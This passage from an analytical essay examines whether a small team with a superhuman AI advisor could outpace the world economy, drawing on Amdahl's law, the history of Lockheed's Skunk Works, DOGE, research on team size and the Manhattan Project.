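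Hanson lists 15 reasons in the *Age of Em* passage, at about a line each. A reader of Muehlhauser's post complained that the works Hanson cites support his assertions much less strongly than he suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed. Hanson also told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, a forecast that now looks wrong. But his point about the economy compares one group's growth with everyone else's, so it doesn't depend on that forecast.

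A team that starts with one hundred-thousandth of world output, or roughly $1 billion a year, would have to double its output nearly 17 times to match today's world total. If it doubled every year while the world economy doubled every 15, it would catch up in about 18 years. To catch up in one year, it would have to double about every three weeks. Very few plans need anything like this growth. Lockheed's U-2 gave the United States something no other country had, yet Lockheed remained a tiny part of the economy.

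Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a decisive strategic advantage for a related reason. Hundreds of thousands of people know how to build AI systems, and most of them work for private companies, so they think no country could keep its methods secret for long. They also think a lead of a few months hardly matters when AI's effects take decades to arrive. That conclusion depends on the estimate of decades. If a small team could finish a one-off task in three months, a three-month lead would be enough.

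### How the slow part limits the whole

A short formula expresses the institutional argument more exactly. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Let p be the share of a plan's time that can move inside the team, and let the team do that part s times faster. If the original plan takes one unit of time, the outside part still takes 1 − p and the inside part now takes p/s. The plan as a whole therefore runs faster by a factor of

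1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If a plan takes 100 weeks and 80 weeks of the work can move inside the team, p is 0.8. A team that works ten times faster finishes its part in 8 weeks, but the other 20 weeks do not shrink, so the plan takes 28 weeks and runs 3.6 times faster. Even with an infinitely fast team, it would still take 20 weeks, so it could never run more than 5 times faster.

| Share inside the team (p) | Team 10 times faster | Team 100 times faster | No limit on team speed |
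|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Extra speed inside the team soon stops helping much. With p at 0.8, going from a team that is 10 times faster to one that is 100 times faster raises the overall gain from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping the team at 10 times faster and halving the outside share, from 20 percent to 10, raises it from 3.6 to 5.3. A factor of ten is also a high estimate for people with an advisor, since advice can shorten the thinking but does little to shorten the time it takes to machine a part.

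The XP-80 is a rough example. Johnson's team spent about 40 of the 214 days between the go-ahead and the first flight waiting for a replacement engine. Working faster would not have shortened that wait. If they had done everything else twice as fast, the aircraft would have flown after about 127 days, making the project about 1.7 times as fast overall.

The formula applies when the slow and fast steps happen one after another. When they overlap, it overestimates the total time. The wait for Lockheed's formal contract barely delayed Johnson because his team was building the aircraft meanwhile. The formula can also underestimate the time, because it treats the outside delay as fixed. If teams with advisors sent a regulator ten times as many applications and the regulator hired nobody, the queue would grow and the 20-week wait could become a year.

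### Choosing another plan

Defenders of the small team can reasonably reply that p depends on the plan, and an advisor can suggest a different plan. For instance, an advisor that had foreseen the collapse of the XP-80's air ducts would have saved the 40 days without making anyone work faster.

An advisor can also look for plans that make sense only for a very fast team. Suppose the 100-week plan has an alternative that takes 150 weeks but needs outsiders for only 3 of them. An ordinary team should choose the first plan. A team that works ten times as fast would need 28 weeks for the first and less than 18 for the second. The second plan becomes faster once the team works at about four times the ordinary speed. Johnson did something similar when he bought a machine shop instead of waiting for room in Lockheed's plants.

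Amodei makes a broader version of this reply in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He accepts that shortages of other things will limit what intelligence can do at first, but he expects it to find ways around them over time. He was writing about AI that can order materials and direct experiments itself, so an AI that only advises would probably find fewer workarounds, and find them more slowly. The delay also matters in a race, because a workaround that takes five years to build won't help against a competitor who needs three.

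How well the reply works depends on the goal. Eisenhower wanted photographs of the Soviet Union and did not much mind who took them, so the CIA could do the job when the Air Force would not. Someone who wants hospitals to treat sepsis differently can't go around the hospitals, because they are what has to change. Developing a new drug is somewhere in between, because a clever plan might need fewer trials, but it still needs some, and a regulator has to accept the results.

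Institutions can also close a route after someone has used it. Automated trading probably played a part in the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and regulators responded with new curbs such as circuit breakers, which halt trading. A way around an institution may therefore work only once, which is enough for a one-off task but not for a plan that relies on it every month.

### Directing thousands of workers

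An intermediate view is that the holder of an advisor gives up staying small and builds a large organisation of a new kind. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) describes how AI might transform physical production in three stages. In the first, AI-directed human labour, people still do the physical work and AI tells them how to do it. The second stage is fully automated robot factories, and the third is very small machines that can build almost anything. Both of these later stages need AI that acts.

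Workers might carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones so that the AI could watch them work and give each one specific advice. It could use the same data to improve whole factories, and it could coordinate many people on a complicated project by adjusting the plan as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that all this might raise physical output about tenfold.

| Source of the gain | Estimated factor |
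|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 |
| More people doing manual work | about 2 |
| All three together | about 10 |

The factors multiply to 12, which is rounded down. The first comes from studies of output within firms, which suggest the very best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as average ones. The second comes from the gap between top firms and average ones. The third assumes that large numbers of office workers move into manual jobs because AI has taken over the thinking in their old jobs.

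An advisor in one person's hands would not put the world's office workers out of a job, so the third factor should probably be dropped, leaving a gain of about sixfold. Even that may be too high, since top firms are presumably more productive partly because they employ better workers, and multiplying the two factors counts that advantage twice. The studies also measure how much people and firms already differ, not whether an average worker who receives good instructions can match the best one. Davidson and Hadshar call their paper a rough research note and say that the speed of this stage would depend on regulation and on how well people adapt.

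The scheme also requires the AI to do more than advise. If 10,000 workers each received one instruction a minute, the AI would send 600,000 an hour, far too many for its owner to read and pass on. The owner would have to connect the AI directly to the workers' phones and let it revise its plans on its own. It would then be doing the work of thousands of supervisors.

That might remove one of the usual reasons large organisations are slow. A group of 10,000 people contains about 50 million pairs, but if each person dealt mainly with the AI, there would be only 10,000 links. Such an organisation could perhaps grow large without the layers of managers and meetings that Johnson tried to avoid. It would still have to recruit and pay its workers, obey safety law and persuade people to accept constant monitoring, and nobody could hide it from a government or a competitor.

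Davidson and Hadshar expect the winner of such a process to be a nation that leads in AI and robotics. In a later podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. On this view, superhuman advice is very valuable, but mostly to someone who has a large workforce or can hire one.

### Where the views part

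These writers disagree about a few facts as well as about AI in general. Four questions matter most for a holder who has advice but no AI workforce.

The institutional view implies that a small team needs a patron's protection to skip the normal rules for long. Supporters of small teams can answer that a good enough advisor would find plans that need nobody's permission. How teams fared after losing their patron, or without ever having one, is evidence about which view is right.

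They also disagree about how to handle tasks that require a large amount of work. Davidson and Hadshar's answer is to direct thousands of people. The alternative is to hope that an advisor can usually turn such a task into one that only has to be done once, and it is not obvious how often that is possible.

A team might stay small by buying what it lacks. But contractors deliver at their own speed and may have long queues, so buying a part can just move the delay to another company. Some things, such as a permit or an army's loyalty, are not openly for sale.

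The last unknown is s, the speedup people get from AI advice, for which ten was only an example. If good advice makes a skilled team 30 percent faster and p is 0.8, the whole plan runs only about 1.2 times faster, and the holder might do better to spend the money on a second machine shop.

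## Whether small teams work without powerful protectors

By March 1954 Kelly Johnson had a design for a high-altitude spy plane and a record of building aircraft quickly, but no customer. The Air Force turned the design down in June, and President Eisenhower did not approve it until November. Johnson's team then delivered the first U-2 in about eight months, roughly as long as it had taken to find the project a protector.

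Someone with a superhuman advisor and 50 excellent people could face the same delay. The holder can copy the Skunk Works by hiring well if it was fast because it was small, but if it was fast because powerful people removed obstacles for it, the holder has to win such people over first.

### How the U-2 found a patron

The Air Force had already tried a mild version of the small-team idea. *Unlimited Horizons*, a history published by NASA (Merlin 2015), describes a request that two Air Force specialists drafted in 1953 for a spy plane to be made in small numbers. They recommended passing over Lockheed, Boeing and Convair in favour of Bell and Fairchild, because a small order would matter more to a smaller company. Somebody at the Pentagon told Johnson at Lockheed about the request, and he sent in an unsolicited design.

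According to Invention & Technology's *U-2*, General Curtis LeMay, the head of Strategic Air Command, walked out of a briefing on the plane, complaining that it was a waste of his time. Air Force headquarters disliked the design's single engine and had already committed to a modified bomber from another company, Martin.

Trevor Gardner, a civilian assistant secretary of the Air Force, took the design to Philip Strong at the CIA. Strong showed it to a panel of scientists under Edwin Land, the founder of Polaroid. Allen Donovan of Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory answered the objection that the plane had only one engine. If one of two engines failed, he argued, the other could keep the plane up only at heights where the Soviets could shoot it down, so a second engine would add weight for very little benefit. Land lobbied Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, who was reluctant to take on a large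 technical project. Land and James Killian, the president of MIT, then went to Eisenhower, whose support helped persuade Dulles.

In September 1954 Bell signed an ordinary Air Force contract for its own design, the X-16, and promised a prototype within 18 months. John Seaberg, one of the two specialists behind the original request, judged the Bell and Lockheed designs aerodynamically comparable. Yet Bell, the smaller company with an ordinary customer, expected to take more than twice as long as Lockheed's small unit, which had the president's backing. The comparison is rough because Johnson was adapting an existing fighter and Bell was not. Bell also never got to finish, since the Air Force dropped the X-16 after the U-2 flew.

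### What came from outside the Skunk Works

The CIA paid the first bills from its Contingency Reserve Fund, which spared Johnson the normal accounting. Engines were harder to get, because a separate order to the manufacturer, Pratt & Whitney, might have exposed the secret project. The project's Air Force liaison officer, Colonel Osmond Ritland, helped divert engines that the service had bought for its bombers, tankers and fighters. Pratt & Whitney later committed its whole output of one model to the Air Force, and Ritland's successor took engines meant for Boeing's tanker production line. Johnson had waited about six weeks for a replacement engine in 1943, but by 1955 his patrons could get him engines intended for other aircraft.

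Merlin reports that those engines tended to cut out between 57,000 and 65,000 feet. In one typical case, the pilot had to descend to 35,000 feet before he could restart properly. The same descent over the Soviet Union could have killed him. Pratt & Whitney's next version, with a better fuel system and turbine, almost eliminated the problem.

Ordinary jet fuel would have boiled away at the U-2's altitude. Shell developed a substitute at the urging of Jimmy Doolittle, a retired general who was a Shell vice president and sat on the government panel that Killian chaired. Making several hundred thousand gallons of it used up petroleum products normally used in Flit, a popular insect spray, and caused a national Flit shortage in 1955. James Baker, a Harvard astronomer on Land's panel, designed the camera lenses and ground them himself, and Kodak supplied a lighter film. The Air Force provided transport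 planes, training staff and air traffic controllers. The test site was next to a nuclear proving ground, where the Atomic Energy Commission already restricted the airspace.

Johnson's project staff of 81 was a small part of the U-2 workforce. The CIA's staffing table for 1955 listed 357 people: 92 from the agency, 109 from the Air Force and 156 under contract. At the peak of production on the first 50 aircraft, about 600 people worked at Lockheed's two U-2 plants. These counts probably overlap, so they can't be added together, and they leave out the engineers at Pratt & Whitney and Shell. Lockheed also lent the project its main presses to shape metal parts at night and on Sundays.

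Some parts of the project were tiny. Its CIA headquarters had only 25 people, and Chris Pocock, in comments alongside Richelson, guesses that the number today would be 125. Four engineers and five test pilots, with about 20 support staff, carried out all the development flights. This was possible partly because the Air Force did not insist on its usual eight-phase test programme.

In the earlier formula for the speed of a whole plan, Johnson's people sped up the work inside the team, while his patrons shortened the part that depended on outsiders. Without the diverted engines, he could have had finished airframes with no engines to put in them.

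A patron can also stop the work. Eisenhower gave the CIA a ten-day window for its first flights over the Soviet Union in July 1956. The aircraft worked well, but he ended the flights when he learned that Soviet radar had tracked the planes. He later allowed flights again but insisted on approving each one himself.

### Attempts to move the method elsewhere

Johnson and his successor Ben Rich both wrote memoirs that describe attempts to use the Skunk Works method on other projects. Johnson's best example is the Agena-D, a rocket stage that put American satellites into orbit. By his account, the team building it cut its quality-control staff from 1,206 to 69 and finished in nine months instead of 18. If the figures are right, the project halved its schedule while cutting 94 percent of its inspectors, which suggests that inspection was only one of the things delaying it.

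Removing checks has also gone badly. The historian Stephen Johnson (not Lockheed's Johnson) wrote an account of Air Force weapons development that covers General Bernard Schriever's ballistic missile programme. According to its foreword, the programme's escape from red tape also removed some necessary checks, which led to a series of failed flight tests and to cost overruns. Schriever later extended his procedures to all major Air Force weapons. In the early 1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, used them to tighten central control, so within about a decade procedures for getting around the bureaucracy had become part of it.

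Kelly Johnson used the Cheyenne, an attack helicopter that Lockheed designed for the Army, as an example of what happens without the method. He complained that the Army had 145 people on the project, which it eventually cancelled. Overstaffing may have hurt the Cheyenne, but The Aviationist's *What Went Wrong with the AH-56A Cheyenne Attack Helicopter* (2025) gives other reasons. The cost of each helicopter had risen above $4 million, and a missile fell to the ground in front of onlookers during a demonstration. The Air Force also argued throughout that a 1948 agreement gave it the job of supporting troops from the air, and it was developing its own aircraft to do so. The Army would have faced this dispute even if its office had only ten people.

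Rich's example is the Sea Shadow, an experimental ship that was hard to detect by radar. He first proposed a submarine. *Sea Shadow*, from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, reports that tests on a small model suggested the submarine might be a thousand times harder to detect. The Defense Department showed no interest until Rich applied the idea to surface ships. Rich's memoir, excerpted in SKMurphy's *The Ship That Never Was from Skunk Works by Ben R Rich* (2021), describes how he mentioned the ship to William Perry, the under secretary responsible for stealth, at a meeting about aircraft. Perry ordered DARPA to pay for a study.

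Perry left office with the Carter administration in January 1981, before Lockheed built the ship. Rich writes that his team of six ended up under 85 company managers and 50 Navy overseers, more than 22 supervisors per team member. The ship went to sea, but the Navy never ordered a fleet. Perry could get the project a contract, but he could not make the Navy want the ship, and he was no longer in office to remove the supervisors when they arrived.

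All these staffing figures come from the two men whose reputations depended on the method, and they are suspiciously tidy. Their memoirs credit the method for successful projects and blame other people's bureaucrats for failed ones. Alan Brown, a former manager of the F-117 stealth aircraft, makes a similar claim that is easier to check. Merlin quotes him as saying that the Air Force team overseeing the F-117 had seven people, the one for the F-22 fighter had 130, and the time each aircraft took differed by about the same ratio. That ratio is nearly 19 to one. The F-117 took about five years from the start of full development to service, so by Brown's rule the F-22 should have taken more than 90 years, but it took about 14. A larger oversight team may well slow a project, but by far less than he says.

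### Protected projects that failed

The Skunk Works has also failed when its customers were generous. In 1956 the Air Force began paying it to develop Suntan, a spy plane fuelled by liquid hydrogen, but cancelled the project in 1958 after Johnson concluded that the plane could not fly far enough. The D-21, an unmanned spy plane, flew four missions over China between 1969 and 1971 and brought back no usable photographs. Kirkus Reviews says Rich accentuates the positive in his memoir but acknowledges the failures of the drone and the hydrogen aircraft. DarkStar, another unmanned aircraft, crashed on its second flight in 1996, and the Pentagon cancelled it three years later. NASA had spent about $900 million on the X-33, a prototype for a reusable spacecraft, when it gave up on the project in 2001 after a fuel tank failed in testing.

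These failures had more to do with fuel, materials and flight control than with paperwork, and patrons could not fix them. They are also the kind a superhuman advisor would be most likely to prevent, perhaps by showing at the start that the hydrogen plane would not have the range.

Lockheed Martin's recent losses are harder to use as evidence. In 2025 it took a charge of $950 million on a classified programme in its aeronautics division, which includes the Skunk Works. The company has not said that the Skunk Works runs the programme, so the charge can't be counted among the unit's failures. Secrecy also makes the unit's overall success rate impossible to work out, because outsiders mostly hear about aircraft that entered service or were bad enough to attract attention. According to Merlin, the unit had about 2,000 people and more than 600 programmes in 2013, and roughly 90 percent of the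 work at its site was classified.

In a 1990 speech, Rich was more modest about the method than his memoir might suggest. He doubted that anyone could "bottle it up and sell it as a cure-all" for military purchasing. He said it would work only where everyone involved agreed to keep the team small, give it stable requirements and funding, and leave it alone.

### Starting without permission

Some teams have begun without a patron. Digitopoly's *What does a Skunk Works do?* describes a small group inside Microsoft that investigated the internet in the summer of 1994, before Bill Gates took much interest. Its members risked their jobs, and they were lucky that Gates eventually noticed. So a team without a patron can produce a report or a prototype, particularly in software, where materials cost little. But the group still needed Gates before Microsoft would act on its findings.

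A team can also have money but no one to get its work to customers. Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto developed the mouse and the graphical user interface in the 1970s, but Xerox had great difficulty selling them. Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about innovation, thinks Lockheed's unit did better because it dealt directly with its customers and could negotiate its own sales. Xerox's researchers had to rely on their parent company to sell their work while it was busy selling copiers.

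Digitopoly adds that fitting a skunkworks team's results into the parent's regular operations usually takes about as much effort as the project itself, because the team deliberately did things differently. If 50 people spend a year on a new product, the parent might need another 50 person-years to absorb it, from staff whose managers never asked for the product. The project therefore still needs its patron's protection after the prototype works.

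### Small teams in research

Aircraft projects are few, and participants wrote much of their history. Research papers offer a far larger sample. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) examines more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects to see whether small teams do a different kind of work from large ones. It is an early version of a study that appeared in *Nature* in 2019.

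Their measure, the disruption index, looks at how later papers cite a given paper. N_F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_R is the number that cite only the references. The index is

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

A score of +1 means that later researchers cite the paper but none of the work it built on, so the paper has displaced that work. A score of −1 means that they always cite the paper together with the older work, so it has developed that work further.

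As teams grew from one member to 50, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper in the top 5 percent for citations, but 72 percent more likely to write one in the top 5 percent for disruption. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared the same scientists in teams of different sizes and accounted for the subject of the work.

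They also found that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged money from major government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. They suggest that reviewers may be cautious, that applicants may write what they expect reviewers to like, or that teams may feel bound to the plan they promised. Such a patron narrows the work it pays for. The CIA, by contrast, told Johnson what the U-2 must do and left the rest to him.

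The main finding is now in serious dispute. Huang and Xie (2026) argue in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that it comes mostly from the length of reference lists. Suppose 60 later papers cite only the paper in question, 20 cite both it and at least one of its references, and 120 cite only its references. The paper's disruption index is (60 − 20) / 200, or 0.2. If the same paper had a longer reference list, 10 of the 60 might also cite one of the added references, and another 200 papers might cite only those references. The index would then drop to (50 − 30) / 400, or 0.05, although the paper's contribution is the same.

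Larger teams cite more references, which would tend to lower their disruption index even if team size made no difference to the work. Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until their lists were as short as those of single authors. Disruption then rose with team size instead of falling. They also devised a measure that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean score rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

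In tests, the new measure identified prizewinning and other celebrated papers more reliably than the old index. Given one celebrated paper and one ordinary paper chosen at random, the new measure ranks the celebrated one higher 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the prize or list, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the old index.

Lin, Yang and Wu replied the same month in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). Wu also led the original study, so he is defending his own index, but the reply makes a good point about the new one. A paper with 1,000 citations may have a reference with only 100. Even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the newer paper, the newer paper scores (1,000 − 200) / 1,000, or +0.8, against it. Most reference lists contain many little-cited works, which raise the paper's average score. A 1995 paper that extended an earlier breakthrough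 in atomic physics, and later won its co-author Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. The new index counts 106 of the 107 Nobel papers that the old index counts as developing earlier work as disruptive.

The new measure therefore seems to detect importance better than it detects disruption. Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equal numbers of references, and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. This supports half of the original claim, but doesn't show that small teams more often produce highly disruptive work, which is the half that matters to someone choosing a small team. The two sides disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer. Neither has shown that changing a team's size would change its results.

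Even if the original finding is correct, it may matter less to the holder of an advisor. Wu and colleagues found that small teams draw on older and less popular ideas. A superhuman advisor could suggest such ideas to a team of any size, so a large team might lose much of its disadvantage.

### The Department of Government Efficiency

A small team sent to change a government has a harder job than the Skunk Works, which made things the government had agreed to buy. The United States tried this in 2025. The effort had an unusually powerful patron in President Trump, who signed an executive order on 20 January creating the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which despite its name was not a cabinet department. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, was its public leader. Each agency had to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a lawyer and a personnel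 specialist. The order also required agency heads to give DOGE full access to their unclassified records and computer systems.

Musk said during the 2024 campaign that he could cut at least $2 trillion from federal spending. By January he had lowered the figure to $1 trillion, and in April he told the cabinet to expect $150 billion. DOGE's website later claimed about $214 billion. When Politico checked DOGE's cancelled contracts in August 2025, it could examine $32.7 billion of the claimed savings and found that about $1.4 billion, or roughly 4 percent, was real. DOGE had counted the most an agency could have spent under each contract, and agencies often spend much less. Total federal spending rose by about 4 percent in the 2025 fiscal year, mostly on things DOGE could not cut, such as pensions, health care and interest on the debt.

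It had much more effect on staffing, though other parts of the administration were also pushing for cuts. The government's personnel office counted about 317,000 departures and 68,000 new hires in 2025. Most of those who left had resigned or retired, many after the administration offered them several months' pay to leave.

The courts slowed DOGE but mostly did not stop it. In March 2025 a federal judge in Maryland found that Musk and DOGE had probably violated the Constitution by dismantling the US Agency for International Development, but an appeals court suspended his order ten days later. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit continued, and in July it let the administration keep planning mass layoffs. Congress limited DOGE more lastingly because it decides what the government spends. That summer it voted to cancel about $9 billion of spending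 it had already approved, a small fraction of what DOGE said it had saved.

Musk left at the end of May and fell out publicly with the president within days. In November Scott Kupor, the head of the personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE no longer existed as a centralised body, though its order had given it until 4 July 2026. Many of its staff had taken other jobs in the government.

DOGE's defenders say that spending is the wrong test. They argue that a small team cut the federal workforce faster than any earlier peacetime effort, and that Congress is to blame if the budget kept growing. Kupor said that agencies had adopted DOGE's principles, such as cutting regulations and limiting hiring. Musk said in December 2025 that DOGE had been "somewhat successful", mainly in stopping wasteful payments, but that he would not do it again. The defenders have a point about Congress, but Musk chose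 the $2 trillion target himself, and the limits on his power were public knowledge at the time.

DOGE is weak evidence about how a team with a superhuman advisor would do, because the advisor would surely have warned Musk against that target and might have found better ones. It is better evidence about what a patron can do for a team. Eisenhower could give the U-2 to the CIA because the Air Force did not have to do the work. Trump could order agencies to open their computer systems to DOGE, but he could not give it the power to rewrite a budget, because that power belonged to Congress.

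### Winning a patron with good advice

Johnson's allies spent much of 1954 on work that an AI advisor would do well. The advisor could have told him which officials had reasons to want his aircraft, and it could have prepared Donovan's answer about the second engine before the Air Force raised the objection. It could also have improved the proposal. Seaberg thought Johnson's original engine was too weak and said the one Bell and Fairchild planned to use would make the design competitive. Lockheed switched to that engine only after the Air Force had rejected the first version.

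An advisor could also help its holder keep trying, much as Rich did when he turned his stealth submarine design into a ship. If each of five possible patrons has a 20 percent chance of saying yes, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one agrees is 67 percent. Raising each patron's chance to 40 percent brings that figure to 92 percent.

The advisor could not supply a patron's authority. It has no legal power to spend public money without receipts or take engines off a tanker production line, and could not stop a president from cancelling flights. A new holder would also lack Johnson's record. Perry could say yes to the Sea Shadow in one conversation because he already knew Rich's work on stealth aircraft, and Eisenhower had Killian and Land to vouch for the U-2. An official who receives a brilliant plan from a stranger has no such reason to believe it, and could reasonably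 worry that a very persuasive AI wrote it.

Letting the official question the advisor directly might be the quickest way to earn that trust, but an official who has seen what the advisor can do may decide that the government should own it. LeMay had walked out of the briefing on Johnson's design, but he changed his mind about the aircraft once the CIA was paying for it. According to Invention & Technology, he said, "We'll let them develop it and then we'll take it away from them." To avoid that, the holder could keep the advisor secret and build a reputation through smaller projects, as Johnson had done for two decades before the U-2.

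## What happens when the task needs thousands of people or thousands of units

Kelly Johnson designed the U-2's successor, the A-12, for Richard Bissell, who had also run the U-2 project for the CIA. The agency called the new project OXCART. *Archangel* (Robarge, 2012), the CIA's history of the aircraft, reports that Lockheed beat a rival design from Convair largely because it had delivered the U-2 on time and under budget. Johnson insisted on working exactly as he had on the U-2, and Bissell said he would not want the project on any other terms. The A-12 therefore had the same designer, customer and rules as the U-2, but it was much harder to build and needed far more people.

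### The A-12

The A-12 had to cruise at Mach 3.2, more than four times as fast as the U-2, at around 90,000 feet. Friction with the air would heat most of its skin to between 500 and 600 degrees Fahrenheit, too hot for aluminium, so Lockheed chose a titanium alloy. Some of the titanium had to come secretly from the Soviet Union. Titanium broke the drills and cutting tools that worked on other metals. Johnson's team and its suppliers also had to develop new fuel, lubricants and sealants.

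The contract of February 1960 covered 12 aircraft at a quoted $96.6 million, or about $8 million each. By October 1961 spending had reached $136 million, and officials cut the order to 10 aircraft at a total of more than $161 million, or about $16 million each, twice the original figure. In November 1963 John McCone, the director of the CIA, told President Lyndon Johnson that the 15 aircraft then on order had cost $400 million and would need another $300 million, or nearly $47 million each. McCone's total probably includes items that Lockheed's quotation left out.

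Lockheed had promised the first A-12 for May 1961. It left the factory in February 1962 and made its first official flight on 30 April, almost a year later than planned. Pratt & Whitney had not finished the intended engines, so the aircraft flew with weaker ones and did not reach Mach 3 until July 1963. The CIA declared the A-12 ready for missions in November 1965, nearly six years after giving Lockheed the full go-ahead. The U-2 had taken about a year and a half to reach the same point.

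The design group stayed small. Good Science Project quotes Ben Rich, who led the work on the engine inlets, as counting 75 designers for the whole Blackbird family, which included the A-12 and the Air Force aircraft based on it. But workers built each aircraft essentially by hand, without an assembly line. About 2,400 machinists, mechanics and fabricators worked on the A-12, and in the mid-1960s nearly 8,000 workers were producing one A-12 or variant a month. That is about 670 person-years of work per aircraft, compared with about 50 for the XP-80 prototype, including its design. A team of 81, the size of the U-2's project staff, would have needed more than eight years to build one Blackbird.

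Johnson had to give up some of his rules on the Blackbird program. In *Development of the Lockheed SR-71 Blackbird* (Johnson, 1981), he recalls that the first batch of heat-treated titanium parts was so brittle that a piece would shatter if pushed off a desk. After that, Lockheed put three test pieces through the same treatment as every batch of ten or more parts. By 1981 it had made over 13 million titanium parts and could trace all but the first few back to the pour of molten metal at the mill. Johnson wrote that, for an outfit that hated paperwork, "we really deluged ourselves with it".

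The paperwork was probably necessary. *The Oxcart Story* (McIninch, 1994), a condensed CIA study by several analysts under one pseudonym, reports 49 aircraft in the family. Ignoring spares, each had about 265,000 titanium parts. If one part in a million had a dangerous flaw, about 23 percent of the aircraft would contain at least one flawed part, and that share would rise to 93 percent if the rate were one in 100,000.

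Johnson also resorted to more supervision. In August 1965, with electrical parts failing in the heat and an overseas deployment approaching, he moved to the test site full time. According to his log, he increased supervision of the electrical group by 500 percent and tightened inspection "a great deal". He blamed bad engineering for about a third of the problems. That December an A-12 crashed less than 30 seconds after take-off because an electrician had crossed two sets of wires. The pilot ejected safely.

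The customer's side stayed as small as Johnson's rules required. William Brown, who managed the engine work at Pratt & Whitney, wrote in a paper attached to Johnson's that no more than a dozen people ran the programme for the government. They rarely required advance approval, which Brown thought saved a lot of time. A small office could evidently oversee a project with thousands of workers and more than 300 subcontractors and partners, though it could not build the aircraft.

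Problems with titanium and engines delayed the first A-12, before anyone had to finish a second, and would have delayed a project of any size. The A-12 is therefore a poor test of how well the Skunk Works could produce aircraft in quantity, and the F-117 is a better one.

### Fifty-nine stealth fighters

The F-117 was the first combat aircraft designed to be very hard to detect by radar. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth* (1992), the Skunk Works took as much as possible from other aircraft, including the engines, flight-control computers and navigation system. The plane first flew in June 1981, 31 months after the go-ahead. The workforce grew from a core of about 75 to a few thousand, and about 500 suppliers contributed parts. Development costs rose by 53 percent, and the schedule slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed.

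Rich gave the production figures in a speech in July 1990 at the delivery of the last aircraft, reprinted as *Ben Rich's "Odd-Looking Flying Machine"* (2009). The Skunk Works had built 59 at a rate of eight a year, for an average of $42.6 million each. It had also achieved a 78 percent learning curve. This means that each time the total number built doubles, the cost of the latest one falls to 78 percent of what it was. The cost of the nth aircraft is then

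C(n) = C(1) × n^(log₂ 0.78) ≈ C(1) × n^(−0.36)

where C(1) is the cost of the first.

| Aircraft number | Cost compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 61% |
| 8 | 47% |
| 16 | 37% |
| 32 | 29% |
| 59 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 8% |

The 59th aircraft therefore cost about 23 percent as much as the first. Curves of this kind usually describe hours of labour better than total cost, because practice at installing a bought engine does not lower its price. Still, the saving is large, and a team that stops after one or two units gets almost none of it.

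Workers need fewer hours for each aircraft as they gain practice, so 1,000 aircraft would take about 6.4 times as much work as 59 did, based on the learning curve. If the same workforce stayed on and turned all its practice into speed, it would finish in about 47 years, compared with 125 years at eight a year. Finishing in five years would take more than nine times as many people, which means tens of thousands. An advisor might find improvements that workers would otherwise discover slowly. But even if it cut the work on the first aircraft to what the eighth would have needed, with the same percentage reductions after that, building 1,000 in five years would still take more than four times the workforce.

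The Air Force paid for eight aircraft a year, and the Skunk Works might have been able to build more. For larger numbers, Lockheed used its ordinary plants, which made thousands of P-80s after Johnson's unit had built the first few. Lockheed could do this because it had recently employed more than 90,000 people to build aircraft for the war. A holder whose team had no such company behind it would have to create one or find one willing to manufacture the design.

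Alan Brown, the F-117's first programme manager, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional technicians had to be able to build the aircraft, without needing "Swiss watchmakers". This is good advice for anyone hoping to move from a prototype to large-scale work, and a superhuman advisor could probably follow it well. But following it loses some of the benefit of an elite team, because the design has to suit people the team did not choose.

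The average price of $42.6 million leaves out much of the programme's cost. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990) puts the total at $6.56 billion, including development and construction of the base, or about $111 million per aircraft. The wing that flew them had 2,500 military personnel and 1,000 civilians, or about 59 people per aircraft. Johnson had faced a similar need for support with the SR-71, the Air Force's version of the Blackbird. For several years, one of his main problems was adapting the Skunk Works to supply the training, spare parts and data that the Air Force needed to operate it. The Skunk Works itself also grew. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Skunk Works at 75* (2018) reports that some 4,000 workers attended its 75th birthday celebration.

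### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project needed a huge workforce to build a handful of atomic bombs. It employed about 129,000 people in June 1944, roughly two thirds of them construction workers. The laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, was a small part of the project, but it also grew well beyond early expectations. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran it, at first thought 50 scientists and 50 technicians could do the design work. The laboratory soon outgrew that estimate, and by the end of 1945 about 8,200 people lived at Los Alamos, counting families.

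Most of the Manhattan Project's other workers ran the plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington state, which made the material for the bombs. The project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80 percent of this went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4 percent to Los Alamos. By August 1945 the project had produced one bomb for a test and two for use against Japan.

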